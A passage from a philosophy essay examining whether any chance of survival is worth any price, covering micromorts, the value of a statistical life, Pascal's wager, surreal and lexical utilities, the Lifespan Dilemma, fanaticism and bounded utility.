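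Death would reduce her utility by the same finite amount, about 707, in every row. The payments grow so fast because she is less and less likely to live to spend them. If money can improve her life only up to a point, the payments become infinite at an even lower risk. Someone whose life is already four fifths as good as any sum could make it would refuse every payment for taking a risk of death above one in five.

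If we instead ask what she would pay to avoid certain death, the answer can't be more than $500,000, because that is all she has. So the same life, with the same utility, seems to be worth either an infinite amount or half a million dollars, depending on which question we ask. Broome recognised in 1978 that someone could in theory get a finite figure by asking how much money a man would have to lose to be as badly off as if he were dead, but he saw no real way to do this in practice.

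In a later lecture, *How to value a person's life*, Broome (2022) argues that a 1-in-10,000 risk of death is 1/10,000 as bad as death. The amount of money a person would accept for a risk is not proportional to the risk, he says, because money is worth less to her as death becomes more likely. He compares money to a measuring rod that keeps changing length. He allows that what people would pay to reduce a risk is useful evidence of how they value their lives, if we adjust for what money is worth to them. He adds that spreading a risk among many people may be fairer than imposing it all on one, but he treats fairness separately from how bad the risk is.

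If Broome is right about small risks, the survival argument fails at the step from "survival is valuable" to "any chance of survival is valuable".

### Micromorts and statistical lives

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, worked with risks small enough for the price to be almost proportional to the risk. His unit was the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. In one exercise based on his work, a person imagines that she has a fatal disease and can have a free cure that always works but causes a day of terrible pain. She first decides the most she would pay for a painless cure, say $50,000. She then decides the highest risk of death she would accept if the painless cure were free, say 0.5 per cent. If each is exactly as bad for her as the pain, then paying $50,000 is as bad as taking the 0.5 per cent risk. Dividing $50,000 by 0.005 gives a value of $10 million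 for her life, or $10 per micromort.

She can accept $10 for a micromort, a one-in-a-million risk of death, without agreeing to be killed for $10 million. The woman with $500,000 would accept $1 for a micromort and $1,002 for a risk a thousand times greater, so her price per micromort is almost constant for small risks. For a one-in-two risk, she would want three times as much as that rate implies. Howard's approach also assumes that she would take some risk of death to avoid the pain. If she would take none, it gives no finite value for her life.

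Governments use a similar figure, the value of a statistical life, to decide which safety measures are worth paying for. Pratt and Zeckhauser describe a guardrail at a dangerous spot on a highway that lowers the risk of death by one in a million for each of a million passers-by. On average it saves one life, though nobody can tell whose. If each person would pay $10 for the reduction, the group would pay $10 million in total, which is the value of a statistical life for that group.

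The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, or $14.20 for each one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of death. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department attributes the increase to changes in prices and real incomes. The figure doesn't measure how much an average American could pay to stay alive or would accept to be killed.

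Economists mostly estimate such values from the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs. At $14.20 per micromort, a job that adds a 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year would have to pay $1,420 more a year. The method works only if workers know roughly how dangerous their jobs are, but Pratt and Zeckhauser cite evidence that people overestimate small risks relative to larger ones. Governments have not always spent consistently. In a 1992 US government review of regulations, also cited by Pratt and Zeckhauser, the cost per premature death prevented ranged from $100,000 to $107 million.

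Broome dislikes calling these lives "statistical" because the word suggests that they matter less than real ones. Without the guardrail, somebody does die at the dangerous spot, and that death is as bad as any other.

At the official figure, the first increase offered to the endless buyer, 1 in 10,000, is worth $1,420. Each later increase is a tenth of the one before, so the second is worth only $142. If each offer were priced at $1,000, a healthy person with average preferences would buy once and stop. If the seller lowered his prices to exactly what each increase was worth, she could go on buying forever, but her payments would never total more than $1,578.

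## Giving survival infinite value or strict priority

A person who places only finite value on her life will eventually refuse to give up other goods for a small enough chance of saving it. A defender who thinks she should never refuse has to give survival either infinite value or strict priority, so that no finite good can outweigh it.

### When every chance is worth the same

Suppose that living forever has infinite utility and every other good has finite utility. A 1 per cent chance of living forever then has an expected utility of 0.01 × ∞, which is ∞, and a 99 per cent chance has 0.99 × ∞, which is also ∞. Expected utility theory therefore gives a woman no reason to take a free pill that would raise her chance from 1 to 99 per cent.

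In the seventeenth century, Pascal argued that everyone should try to believe in God because the reward is infinite if God exists. Believing therefore has infinite expected utility at any probability above zero, while not believing has only finite expected utility. In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2003) develops points by Jeffrey and Duff and replies that someone could toss a coin and try to believe only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so tossing the coin has the same expected utility as believing. Monton, in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, defends Pascal but accepts the arithmetic, under which a die with any finite number of sides would do as well as the coin. Someone who ignores the question and goes for a beer also has some chance of ending up a believer, so going for a beer has infinite expected utility too. Hájek concludes that all actions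 tie and practical reasoning becomes useless.

The survival argument has the same problem. A dying woman who refuses an operation and goes to the cinema still has a tiny chance that someone will find a cure in time and that she will live forever. Going to the cinema therefore has the same infinite expected value as having the operation or buying the $1,000 magic bean. Infinite value makes a small chance as compelling as a big one, as the defender wanted, but it also leaves the woman with no more reason to choose the big chance.

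Survival may not be the only source of infinite value, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* point out that rival gods could also be sources of infinite value, as could something inanimate, such as a supreme pleasure machine. If the dying woman thinks there is any chance of an everlasting heaven, dying also has infinite expected utility.

One solution is to add a rule for breaking ties between options with infinite expected utility. Hájek discusses Schlesinger's proposal that a person facing such a tie should maximise her probability of getting the prize. He finds it plausible but points out that Pascal never used it. A defender of the survival argument who adopts this rule no longer relies on expected utility alone, because only the rule ranks one chance of survival above another.

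### Infinite numbers of different sizes

Other repairs keep expected utility but use a different number system. The mathematician John Conway devised the surreal numbers, which include all the ordinary numbers and infinite ones that obey the usual rules of arithmetic. One of these is ω (omega), which is greater than every whole number. ω/2 is less than ω, and ω + 1 is greater. If living forever has a utility of ω, a coin toss for it is worth ω/2 and a die roll is worth ω/6, so Hájek's ties disappear.

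*Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio, 2020) shows that smaller stakes can still matter alongside an infinite one if values are surreal numbers. Its example is three coin tosses that all give an infinite reward for heads. For tails, the first gives nothing, the second gives 10,000 units and the third takes away 10,000. With an ordinary infinity, all three have the same expected value. With surreal numbers, they are worth ω/2, ω/2 + 5,000 and ω/2 − 5,000, where ω is the value of the infinite reward, so the second ranks highest and the third lowest, as we would expect.

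Suppose, then, that a dying woman can have a free treatment with a 1 per cent chance of success or spend all her savings on one with a 99 per cent chance. Success is worth ω. If she keeps her savings, they are worth 100 units to her, whether or not the treatment works. The free treatment comes to 0.01ω + 100 and the expensive one to 0.99ω. The expensive one is better by

0.99ω − (0.01ω + 100) = 0.98ω − 100,

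which is still infinite. The theory again tells her to buy the better chance.

But the repair also requires her to buy a chance that is hardly better at all. If spending her savings would raise the 1 per cent chance by only one in a billion, she would gain ω/1,000,000,000 − 100, which is also infinite. This brings back the endless buyer, because she has the same kind of reason to give up everything she owns for an extra one in a billion as she has to prefer a 99 per cent chance to a 1 per cent chance.

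Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, replaces single utilities with relative ones. A relative utility is the ratio of how far two prospects lie above a common baseline, so it can be finite even if both lie infinitely far above it. If death is the baseline and prospects are compared with certain survival, a 1 per cent chance of survival scores 0.01 and a 99 per cent chance scores 0.99. The higher chance therefore ranks above the lower, but any finite good, such as a lifetime's savings, scores 0 on this scale.

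Hájek also considers averaging utility over infinite time. An endless life worth one unit a day has a long-run average of 1. A life that ends has an average of zero, however good it was, because infinite time without utility follows it. A 1 per cent chance of the endless life therefore has an expected average of 0.01. This method ranks chances of immortality correctly, but it gives the same value to dying at thirty and dying at ninety.

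With surreal numbers, a buyer can still refuse some offers. The number 1/ω is an infinitesimal, greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. If she gives the magic bean a 1/ω probability of working, its expected utility is ω × 1/ω = 1, and she should pay no more than one unit for it. Chen and Rubio describe someone who would accept a free ticket in a lottery with infinitely many equally likely tickets but would not pay anything for it. Such a person must give winning an infinitesimal probability. That might be sensible for a stranger's bean, but it doesn't help with a treatment that the buyer thinks has one chance in a trillion, because a trillionth of ω is still infinite.

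### Survival first, everything else second

Strict priority doesn't require giving survival an infinite value. Each prospect has two numbers, the survival chance s and the expected value e of everything else. Someone who gives survival strict priority chooses the prospect with the higher s and considers e only if the values of s are exactly equal. Hájek uses this structure for another version of Pascal's wager, with "heavenly" value first and "earthly" value second, and compares it to looking up two-letter words in a dictionary. Strict priority is even more demanding than surreal utility, because even an infinitesimal increase in s outweighs any finite gain in e.

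This ranking satisfies three of the four axioms of expected utility theory. It is complete because, for any two prospects, she prefers the one with the higher s, prefers the one with the higher e if they tie on s, and is indifferent if they tie on both. It is transitive for the same reason that alphabetical order is.

To check independence, take a prospect X with s = 0.90 and e = 50, and a prospect Y with s = 0.89 and e = 1,000. She prefers X. Now suppose one coin toss gives her either X or Z, with Z having s = 0.50 and e = 10, and another gives her either Y or Z. The first toss has s = 0.70 and e = 30, and the second has s = 0.695 and e = 505. She still prefers the first, because mixing in Z halves the gap in survival chance but can't close or reverse it. If X and Y had tied on s, the two tosses would have tied on s as well, and e would have settled both choices in the same way.

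An agent who gives survival strict priority violates only the continuity axiom, because she refuses every extra risk of death, however small. *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* describes a similar model by Bartha, DesRoches and Steel, which violates continuity for gambles that may end in catastrophe but satisfies every other standard axiom. So anyone who uses the axioms to argue that strict priority is irrational has to rely entirely on continuity.

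With surreal utilities, the failure is slightly narrower. If living is worth ω, living with an extra dollar ω + 1 and dying 0, she breaks even on a gamble for the dollar when her chance of living is ω/(ω + 1), so she would accept a risk of death of up to 1/(ω + 1). That risk is infinitesimal, and she would refuse any risk that is a positive real number. Chen and Rubio's theory keeps a form of continuity only because it allows surreal probabilities when prospects are mixed.

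### How seldom the second criterion matters

Under strict priority, a woman considers the rest of her life only when two options give her exactly the same chance of survival, which almost never happens. The second number makes strict priority sound more reasonable than it is, because readers may take it to mean that she looks after her safety first and then gets on with her life.

Suppose she is choosing between a concert and an evening at home. She loves the concert hall, but crossing two roads to get there would lower her chance of surviving the night by one in a hundred million. She has to stay at home. If she then wants to cook, she has to choose the dish that is least likely to choke or burn her. Her taste in food matters only if two dishes are exactly equally dangerous. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, explain why the problem remains even though life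 and death are all-or-nothing. An outcome can score only 1 or 0 for survival, but a prospect can score anything in between, and the slightest difference decides the choice no matter how much she loses in other ways.

A defender might propose that she treat very small differences in survival chance as ties, say those below one in a million. Suppose she can stay at home, see a film or go to a more distant concert. The film is 0.6 in a million riskier than staying at home, and the concert is 0.6 in a million riskier than the film. She enjoys the concert most and staying at home least, so she prefers the concert to the film and the film to staying at home. But the concert is 1.2 in a million riskier than staying at home, which she can't ignore, so she prefers staying at home to the concert. Her preferences now form a cycle, and she has lost the transitivity that strict priority had kept. She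 could avoid the cycle by rounding every survival chance to the nearest millionth, but two chances that differ by a trillionth can fall on opposite sides of a rounding point, and that trillionth will then override everything else she cares about.

She also has to decide which period of survival comes first. Suppose an operation carries a 2 per cent risk of killing her today but raises her chance of being alive in ten years from 50 to 80 per cent. She must refuse it if surviving the day has priority, and accept it if surviving the decade does. Most people would want to weigh the early risk against the later gain, but strict priority provides no way to trade one chance of survival against the other.

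### A penny against a minute risk of death

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave a famous example of what continuity implies, which Chanel and Chichilnisky (2011) retell in *Valuing life*. Most people prefer five cents to two cents, and two cents to death. If rationality requires continuity, then to be rational they must accept some small enough risk of death to get five cents instead of two. Arrow admitted that this may sound "outrageous at first blush". At the US government's figure of $14.2 million for a statistical life, a penny would compensate for a risk of death of about 1 in 1.4 billion.

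In *The fallacy of the one-sided bet*, Gelman reports that when he asks students how much money they would accept for a one-in-a-billion chance of immediate death, they commonly say no amount would be enough. He then explains that they cross the street to save a dollar on a purchase, even though a car might hit them. In his view, they have looked at only half of the problem. The question makes the risk of death vivid, and they overlook that they already take such risks for small gains.

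Arrhenius and Rabinowicz accept that people cross busy streets to hunt for bargains, but they don't think this settles whether someone who refuses such a risk, because in her view it isn't worth taking, is being unreasonable. Stefánsson agrees in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, where his example is going back across the road for a dropped £5 note. He adds that people who do this may not be thinking about cars at all, in which case we can infer little from their behaviour about how they weigh the note against their lives.

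Gelman's point is still a good test of sincerity. If a student remembers the cars, thinks it over and crosses the street anyway, she doesn't give her survival strict priority, whatever she says about the one-in-a-billion chance. To live by her answer, she would have to give up nearly every errand. But Arrhenius and Rabinowicz are right that she could be consistent by staying at home. That would be unusual, but an example about what most people do can't show that she is irrational.

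In *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making*, Lehmann defends a similar refusal to trade when survival is what a person stands to gain rather than lose. A patient will die within weeks unless she has an operation, which will either give her a long and happy life or kill her immediately. Continuity implies that if the chance of success is low enough, she should decline the operation and live out her remaining weeks. Lehmann thinks a patient can reasonably have such a threshold, but he doesn't consider her irrational if she would choose the operation however small its chance of success. He explains this preference by giving the long life infinite utility.

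A stronger argument for continuity starts from gambles that hardly anyone refuses. Larry Temkin proposed it, and Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found a mistake in his proof and supplied a better one. Applied to length of life, it goes like this. Suppose a woman thinks that 30 more years for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of 40 or 20. She also thinks that 20 years is as good as an even chance of 30 or 10, and that 10 years is as good as an even chance of 20 or immediate death. We can now replace the 20 years in the first gamble with the second gamble, and the 10 years in that one with the third. So 30 years for certain is as good to her as this prospect:

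| Further life | Probability |
|---|---|
| 40 years | 1/2 |
| 30 years | 1/4 |
| 20 years | 1/8 |
| none | 1/8 |

She has accepted a one-in-eight risk of dying immediately to gain at most ten years. With smaller steps, each gamble looks even more harmless.

To avoid the conclusion, she has to give up transitivity, deny that she can swap one prize for another equally good one, or refuse at least one of the gambles. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz choose the last option. They argue that the series passes at some point from satisfactory to unsatisfactory lives, and that someone guaranteed a satisfactory life may reasonably refuse to risk it for a small gain. The line between the two is vague, so no particular step looks like the one to refuse, just as removing any single grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap.

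This is a fair defence of refusing some risks, but it isn't enough to support the survival argument. If staying alive today has strict priority, the break comes at the last step of the series, between a short life and none. A woman with one day left would have to refuse an almost certain thirty years if accepting carried a one-in-a-billion risk of losing that day. It is hard to see why the last day should differ in kind from all the others. If only an endless life has infinite value, the break comes at the other end of the series, and she can trade her finite years against one another in the ordinary way as long as her chance of living forever stays the same.

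Stefánsson describes a more moderate way to reject continuity. A person might refuse any risk of catastrophe for a marginal improvement but accept a small risk for a sufficiently large one. She would not risk her life for a penny, but she might to cure her blindness. He grants that some people would refuse the risk however large the improvement, but finds that too extreme. "No one should risk death for a penny" therefore doesn't imply "no one should risk death for anything", and many people who accept the first claim would reject the second.

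### A million refusals

Suppose someone offers a woman $1 to take a one-in-a-billion risk of death. At the government's figure, a risk that small is worth about 1.4 cents, so the offer is some seventy times the going rate. She refuses because she won't risk her life for a dollar. She then gets the same offer another 999,999 times and always refuses. If she had accepted every time, she would have had $1 million (assuming she survived), and her total risk of death would have been

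1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1 per cent.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call this a challenging objection. They answer that a decision can be reasonable on its own even if it would be unreasonable as a general policy, so she can turn down one dollar without committing herself to turning down a million of them.

How far this helps depends on whether she would accept all the offers as a package. If she would refuse $1 million for a 0.1 per cent risk, her preferences are consistent, and by refusing each offer she gives up nothing that she wanted more than safety. Someone who gives survival strict priority is in this position. But if she would take the package, as many people might, she prefers accepting a million offers to accepting none. If she also preferred accepting none to one, one to two, and so on up to a million, transitivity would imply that she preferred none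 to a million. So she must be willing at some point to take an extra one-in-a-billion risk for an extra dollar.

She can't single out the first offer as the one that takes her from safety to danger, because she was never completely safe. Her chance of dying that day anyway was much greater than one in a billion. Since she already faced some risk before the first offer, whatever makes the five-hundred-thousandth offer acceptable also applies to the first. The defence of single refusals works best when she can be sure that an offer is unlike anything else in her life, and she can't be sure of that when the offer is a tiny risk for a small reward.

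### One pill in a billion

Chanel and Chichilnisky tested how people respond to such offers. In February 1998, members of a research centre in quantitative economics received an e-mail asking them to imagine a billion identical pills, one of which contained deadly poison. If they chose a pill, swallowed it and survived, they would receive a million francs, tax-free. Chanel and Chichilnisky convert this to $220,000, but the exchange rate they quote gives a figure closer to $170,000. Of the 64 people who answered, 33 refused and 31 accepted.

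The refusals are hard to attribute to ignorance of statistics, since 84 per cent of the group had taken or taught graduate courses in the subject. If we divide the payment by the risk, each person who refused valued their life at more than €152 trillion, about seven times the world's annual income at the time. For someone with fifty years left to live, a one-in-a-billion risk of immediate death shortens life by an average of 1.6 seconds.

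In January 2009, Chanel and Chichilnisky repeated the question with 57 of the original 64 people and 63 newer members of the centre. Of these 120 people, 77 refused, or 64 per cent. Of the 57 who answered both times, 15 had changed their minds, 12 of them from yes to no. Nine of the 15 had become parents or had more children in between. One, who had two children, wrote of not wanting to add any risk, however tiny. Another went from no to yes after reflecting that everyday life involved much bigger risks for much smaller rewards, which is Gelman's argument.

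Chanel and Chichilnisky conclude that expected utility theory can't account for the refusals because it assumes continuity. Their alternative adds a second term to expected utility. When there are only a few possible outcomes, it works roughly like a weighted average of a prospect's expected utility and its worst possible result. Blasco and Chichilnisky (2018), in *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, work out an example for someone who values her life at $3 million. If expected utility gets less than about 93 per cent of the weight, she refuses $220,000 however many pills are in the pile. But if expected utility gets 90 per cent of the weight, she would accept any sum above $300,000 if the pile were large enough. So survival does not have strict priority even in the theory designed to explain the refusals.

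The theory also has trouble with background risk. In the example, a person who refuses the pill is certain to live. Real people can die on any day, with or without the pill, so death is also the worst possible result of refusing. If the extra term depends only on the worst possible result, it gives them no reason to refuse.

Some of the refusals are consistent with expected utility theory. A person should refuse if the money would improve her life by less than a billionth of what she would lose by dying. One respondent, newly married with twins, wrote of being "fully happy" and wanting nothing more, and for someone like that the money might add almost nothing. Blasco and Chichilnisky find that a strong enough aversion to risk can explain some refusals with a value of life between $1.7 million and $7 million. One of their formulas does this without implying absurd timidity about small bets,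 since under it an even chance of $100 or $200 is still worth $149.98. No formula of this kind can explain people who would refuse any amount of money, and Blasco and Chichilnisky say that some of the subjects would. But other respondents were making a trade-off, since they said that the sum was too small or that they would have accepted if they had been very poor.

The experiment was limited because nobody faced a real pill or a real payment. Chanel and Chichilnisky argue that their colleagues had no reason to lie and that money often makes little difference to answers in experiments, but they acknowledge that they didn't observe actual behaviour. The sample was also small and came from a single workplace. Each person answered one question about one sum and one probability, so the refusals alone can't tell us whether a larger payment or a smaller risk would have changed the answer. Chanel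 and Chichilnisky suggest that many people who refused were thinking about the poison and ignored the odds. If so, the answers reflect how frightening the question was, and are weak evidence of a considered view that no amount of money can make up for any risk.

The question was also about accepting money to take on a risk, while the survival argument is about paying to reduce one. Chanel and Chichilnisky note that these two prices often differ considerably. Someone who won't swallow the pill for a million francs may still be unwilling to pay that much to remove a one-in-a-billion risk she already faces.

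## Very long lives and very small chances

A defender of the survival argument doesn't need infinite value or strict priority if the value of a life grows without limit as it gets longer. Each life then has a finite value, but for any chance above zero, there is a lifespan so long that having that chance of living it is worth more than the certainty of an ordinary life.

To see why, let U(T) be the utility of living another T years, and count immediate death as zero. Suppose a woman can have 40 more years for certain. A chance p of living T years instead has an expected utility of p × U(T), so she should take it if

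U(T) > U(40) / p.

If U is unbounded, some T satisfies this no matter how small p is. If she values every year equally, any T above 40/p will do.

She doesn't escape this conclusion just because extra years are worth less and less to her. Suppose U(T) is the natural logarithm of T + 1, so that going from 99 years to 999 adds only as much utility as going from 9 to 99. A sure 40 years is then worth 3.71. To be better, a one-in-a-million chance has to offer a life worth more than 3.71 million. That life would last a finite number of years, though the number has about 1.6 million digits.

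This version supports less than the survival argument claims. For any chance, however small, some life is long enough to make that chance valuable, but it doesn't follow that every chance of a life of a given length is worth much. If all years are worth the same, a one-in-a-trillion chance of another 40 years is worth about a thousandth of a second of life. To keep her buying at the same price, the seller has to promise longer lives as the chances shrink.

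### The Lifespan Dilemma

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Lifespan Dilemma*, a buyer starts with an 80 per cent chance of living 10^(10^10) years (1 followed by ten billion zeros) and a 20 per cent chance of dying within an hour. For a penny, a seller multiplies her survival chance by 0.999999, which lowers it to 79.99992 per cent, and replaces her lifespan of T years with one of 10^T years. He then offers the same trade again.

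In the essay, only the first of these trades costs a penny and the rest are free. After n trades, the buyer's survival chance is 0.8 × 0.999999^n, which falls to 1 per cent after about 4.4 million trades. If the seller charged a penny every time, those trades would cost her about $44,000. The essay continues until her chance is 1 in 10^1,000, which takes 2.3 billion trades and would cost $23 million at the same price.

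If her utility is the logarithm of her lifespan, she should still accept every trade, because the first one alone raises the logarithm (to base 10) from ten billion to 10^(10 billion). A utility that grows far more slowly could stop her for a while. Suppose the utility of a lifespan is the number of tens in the tower of powers that expresses it. The original lifespan, 10^(10^10), then has a utility of 3, and each trade adds 1. After about a million trades, gaining another unit no longer makes up for losing a millionth of her chance of survival, so she stops with that chance at 29 per cent. But the seller can then offer bigger jumps, and as long as her utility is unbounded, some jump will be big enough for her to accept. In a second series of trades in the essay, he replaces a tower of ten tens with a tower whose height is itself that number.

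The essay credits Wei Dai with the underlying argument against unbounded utility. Dai pointed out that unbounded utility commits a person to giving up an 80 per cent chance of a very long life for a tiny chance of a longer one. Yudkowsky added the series of small trades, which makes the conclusion harder to avoid because anyone who rejects the final gamble has to refuse some particular trade along the way, and each one looks favourable. Yudkowsky admitted that the dilemma confused him and left it unsolved.

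At the end of the first series, the seller offers to restore the original 80 per cent chance for another penny, and the buyer pays. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of her lifespan would refuse, since she ranks the final gamble above the one she started with. The buyer who pays to go back has circular preferences.

### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) tell a similar story with smaller numbers. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is 0.999^50,000, less than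 1 in 10^21, so its owner almost certainly dies that night. Petra Kosonen points out in *Tiny probabilities of great value* that the same person could have stopped at ten billion years, with a chance of more than 99 per cent of getting them.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking such prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. Applied to lifespans, these are:

- **Recklessness.** However long a sure life is, and however small a chance is, that chance of some much longer finite life is better. This is almost the same as fanaticism.
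- **Timidity.** In some cases, no increase in lifespan, however large, makes up for a slight reduction in the chance of getting it.
- **Non-transitivity.** The theory's rankings violate transitivity.

Suppose a theory is transitive and not timid, and count a 0.1 per cent cut in a person's chance as slight. The theory ranks a 0.999 chance of some longer life above 100 years for certain, a 0.999² chance of some still longer life above that, and so on. After 27,618 steps, the chance is below one in a trillion. By transitivity, the theory ranks this last prospect above the 100 certain years. The same steps work from any starting lifespan down to any chance above zero, so the theory is reckless. A stricter standard for what counts as slight only adds steps.

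The proof doesn't assume expected utility theory, so giving up that theory doesn't avoid the problem. Ordinary caution about risk doesn't avoid it either. In Lara Buchak's alternative theory, a cautious person gives the good outcomes of a gamble less weight than their probabilities. Someone who squares the probability, for example, treats a one-in-a-million chance as one in a trillion, but if utility is unbounded, a long enough life still makes up for the lower weight.

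Someone who maximises expected utility has transitive preferences, so she must be either reckless or timid. She is reckless if her utility is unbounded. If it is bounded, she is timid, because once a life is close to the limit, any further improvement is too small to justify even a slight risk.

### Wilkinson's argument for fanaticism

Wilkinson uses the devil's trades as one argument for fanaticism, but he allows that rejecting one of the trades may seem only a minor drawback. He gives more weight to an argument about things that our choices can't affect. *Tiny probabilities of great value* presents a simple version of this argument, following the work of the philosopher Jeffrey Russell.

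Suppose you can either create one happy life for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of creating 11. A distant planet will also have between 0 and 10 happy lives, whatever you choose. There is a 10 per cent chance that it will have none, and a 9 per cent chance of each number from 1 to 10. Your gamble would succeed exactly when the planet has none. The totals for the two places together are as follows.

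| Total happy lives | Probability if you play safe | Probability if you gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| each number from 2 to 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

Gambling moves one percentage point of probability from the worst total to the best and changes nothing else, so it must be better overall by stochastic dominance, a principle few people would deny. If the distant planet is irrelevant to your choice, the gamble must also be better on its own. The same construction shows that a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,001 lives is better than one life for certain, and it works for any smaller chance with a large enough prize. Anyone who rejects fanaticism must therefore reject stochastic dominance or let the choice depend on a planet she can't affect. Wilkinson compares letting it depend on the planet to having to study ancient Egypt before deciding what to do today.

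Russell objects that the principle about distant planets contradicts stochastic dominance once prospects have infinitely many possible outcomes. Suppose we flip a dime until it lands heads, which takes n flips. One game pays 2^n happy lives, and a worse game pays 2^n − 1. If distant events are irrelevant, playing the better game on two planets must be better than playing the worse one on both. But we can link the two worse games by flipping a penny to decide which planet gets a single life and which gets 2^(n+1) − 1. Each planet still has the right odds for the worse game, yet the total is always 2^(n+1), exactly what two copies of the better game would pay if both used the same dime. Wilkinson defends the principle by applying it only when events on the two planets are independent. That avoids this contradiction, and he can still derive fanaticism from the narrower principle.

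Fanaticism can also conflict with dominance. Suppose a woman values every year of her life equally and can play a game that gives her 2^n years, where n is again the number of flips. The game's expected value is infinite, so she prefers playing it to any lifespan she could win. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory ranks some gamble above each of its possible outcomes, or else violates an even more basic principle of dominance.

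They also show that a reckless person can't ignore infinite outcomes. If she prefers a tiny chance of some enormous finite life to 100 guaranteed years, she must like the same chance of living forever at least as much. So any chance of endless life, however small, outweighs any finite life. Once she thinks endless life is possible, the finite version of the survival argument therefore leads back to Pascal's problem. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), which proposes a way to measure infinite totals, notes that problems similar to fanaticism also arise with large finite values, and suggests that better mathematics of infinity probably won't remove fanaticism.

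*In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) replies to all the arguments for fanaticism. Barrett claims that some of them work against only some ways of rejecting fanaticism, and that the rest raise nearly identical problems for fanatics. If he is right, these arguments give us no reason to give up the common-sense view that a gamble that will almost certainly fail is worse than a sure good.

Wilkinson's argument is weaker still when a person is deciding about her own life. The years of one life belong together in a way that happy lives on different planets do not, so a woman can reasonably care more about getting another fifty years if she has only five coming than if she has five thousand. Wilkinson limits his case to moral choices. He discusses Bradley Monton's objection that expected value is a good guide when someone can repeat a gamble many times, but each of us lives only once. Wilkinson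 thinks it "quite appropriate" for people choosing for themselves to care about how their lives actually go.

Another of his arguments depends on the principle that multiplying all the values in two prospects by the same number doesn't change which is better. He accepts that the principle fails for amounts of things with only instrumental value, such as dollars or apples, because the first apple can be worth more than the hundredth. The survival argument treats life as a means to other things, so the principle may well fail for years of life too.

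### Putting a limit on the value of a life

If utility is bounded, small enough chances of survival can't outweigh a good life that a person already has. Suppose the utility of another T years is

U(T) = 1 − e^(−T/100).

This starts at zero, rises quickly at first and approaches 1 without ever reaching it. A sure 40 years is worth 0.33. Since an endless life is worth only 1, a woman with this utility should give up the 40 years for a chance of one only if that chance is at least 33 per cent. For a chance of 100 years, the minimum is 52 per cent. She would turn down the first trade in the Lifespan Dilemma, because she already has almost all the value a longer life could give her. She would accept three of the devil's trades and then stop, with a 99.7 per cent chance of living 1,000 years.

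The 100 in the formula sets how quickly extra years lose their value. A larger number makes her more willing to gamble.

| Number in the formula | Smallest chance of endless life worth 40 sure years | Where she stops trading with the devil |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 1,000 years, with a 99.7% chance |
| 10,000 | 1 in 250 | 100,000 years, with a 99.5% chance |
| 1 million | 1 in 25,000 | 10 million years, with a 99.3% chance |
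| 1 billion | 1 in 25 million | 10 billion years, with a 99.0% chance |

The last row shows that a bound doesn't guarantee moderation. Someone who gives up 40 good years for one chance in 25 million is not strictly a fanatic, since she would refuse one in 50 million, but most people would think her reckless.

A low bound causes a different problem. Near the limit, even a tiny risk can outweigh a huge gain. With 100 in the formula, a woman who is certain to live another 2,000 years should refuse to trade them for a trillion years if the trade carries a one-in-a-hundred-million risk of immediate death. The extra years would add about 0.000000002 to her utility, and the risk would subtract five times as much.

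The devil's fourth trade looks bad to her because it risks her whole life. Beckstead and Thomas give an argument, in terms of lives saved, in which each step risks much less. Suppose a woman has a 9.9 per cent chance of living 10,000 years and a further 0.1 per cent chance of living 999 years. She can raise the 10,000 years to 100,000 by letting the 999 fall to 998. It seems obvious that she should. But with 100 in the formula, she should refuse, because an extra 90,000 years on top of 10,000 is worth less to her than a 0.1 per cent chance of one more year on top of 998. If she kept accepting such trades, she would eventually lose the 0.1 per cent chance in return for a vastly longer life in the other case. To avoid recklessness, a theory must imply that she should refuse some trade in the series.

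Even an ordinary coin toss can produce strange results. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a toss where heads gives a happy life and tails gives an hour of misery. You can choose whether the happy life would last 10 billion or 10^80 years, but choosing the longer life adds one second to the misery. If 10 billion years is close enough to the limit, the rational choice is to give up the extra years to avoid a half chance of the extra second.

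Barrett thinks results like these are worse than fanaticism. In one of his examples, a bounded theory ranks a tiny chance of adding one life to a nearly empty world above the near certainty of adding 10^60 lives to a populous one. The same problem can arise within a single life. Suppose a woman is almost certain to live 10,000 years but has a one-in-a-billion chance of living only one year. With 100 in the formula, she should prefer an extra year in the unlikely case to an extra million years in the likely one. Barrett proposes ignoring tiny chances of making an enormous difference instead of limiting how good outcomes can be.

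He directs his criticism mainly at moral choices, where it is hard to believe that saving a child matters less because many other people are already happy. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) contains a related result, that if we add up the value of different people's lives, bounded theories sometimes favour prospects that are better for no one and worse for some. A person choosing only for herself doesn't face that problem. In *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, a discussion of Wilkinson's paper, one defender of fanaticism found it "at least a little plausible" that individuals should effectively have bounded utility, though not in moral decisions. The examples that make a bound look worst also concern lives of thousands of years or more, and nobody knows from experience what the last centuries of such a life would be worth.

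### Boredom and discounting

A bound needs some justification besides the wish to avoid bad gambles. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that the value of extra years of happy life is bounded, but they cite Bernard Williams for the best-known case that it is. Williams thought that a person would run out of reasons to go on living.

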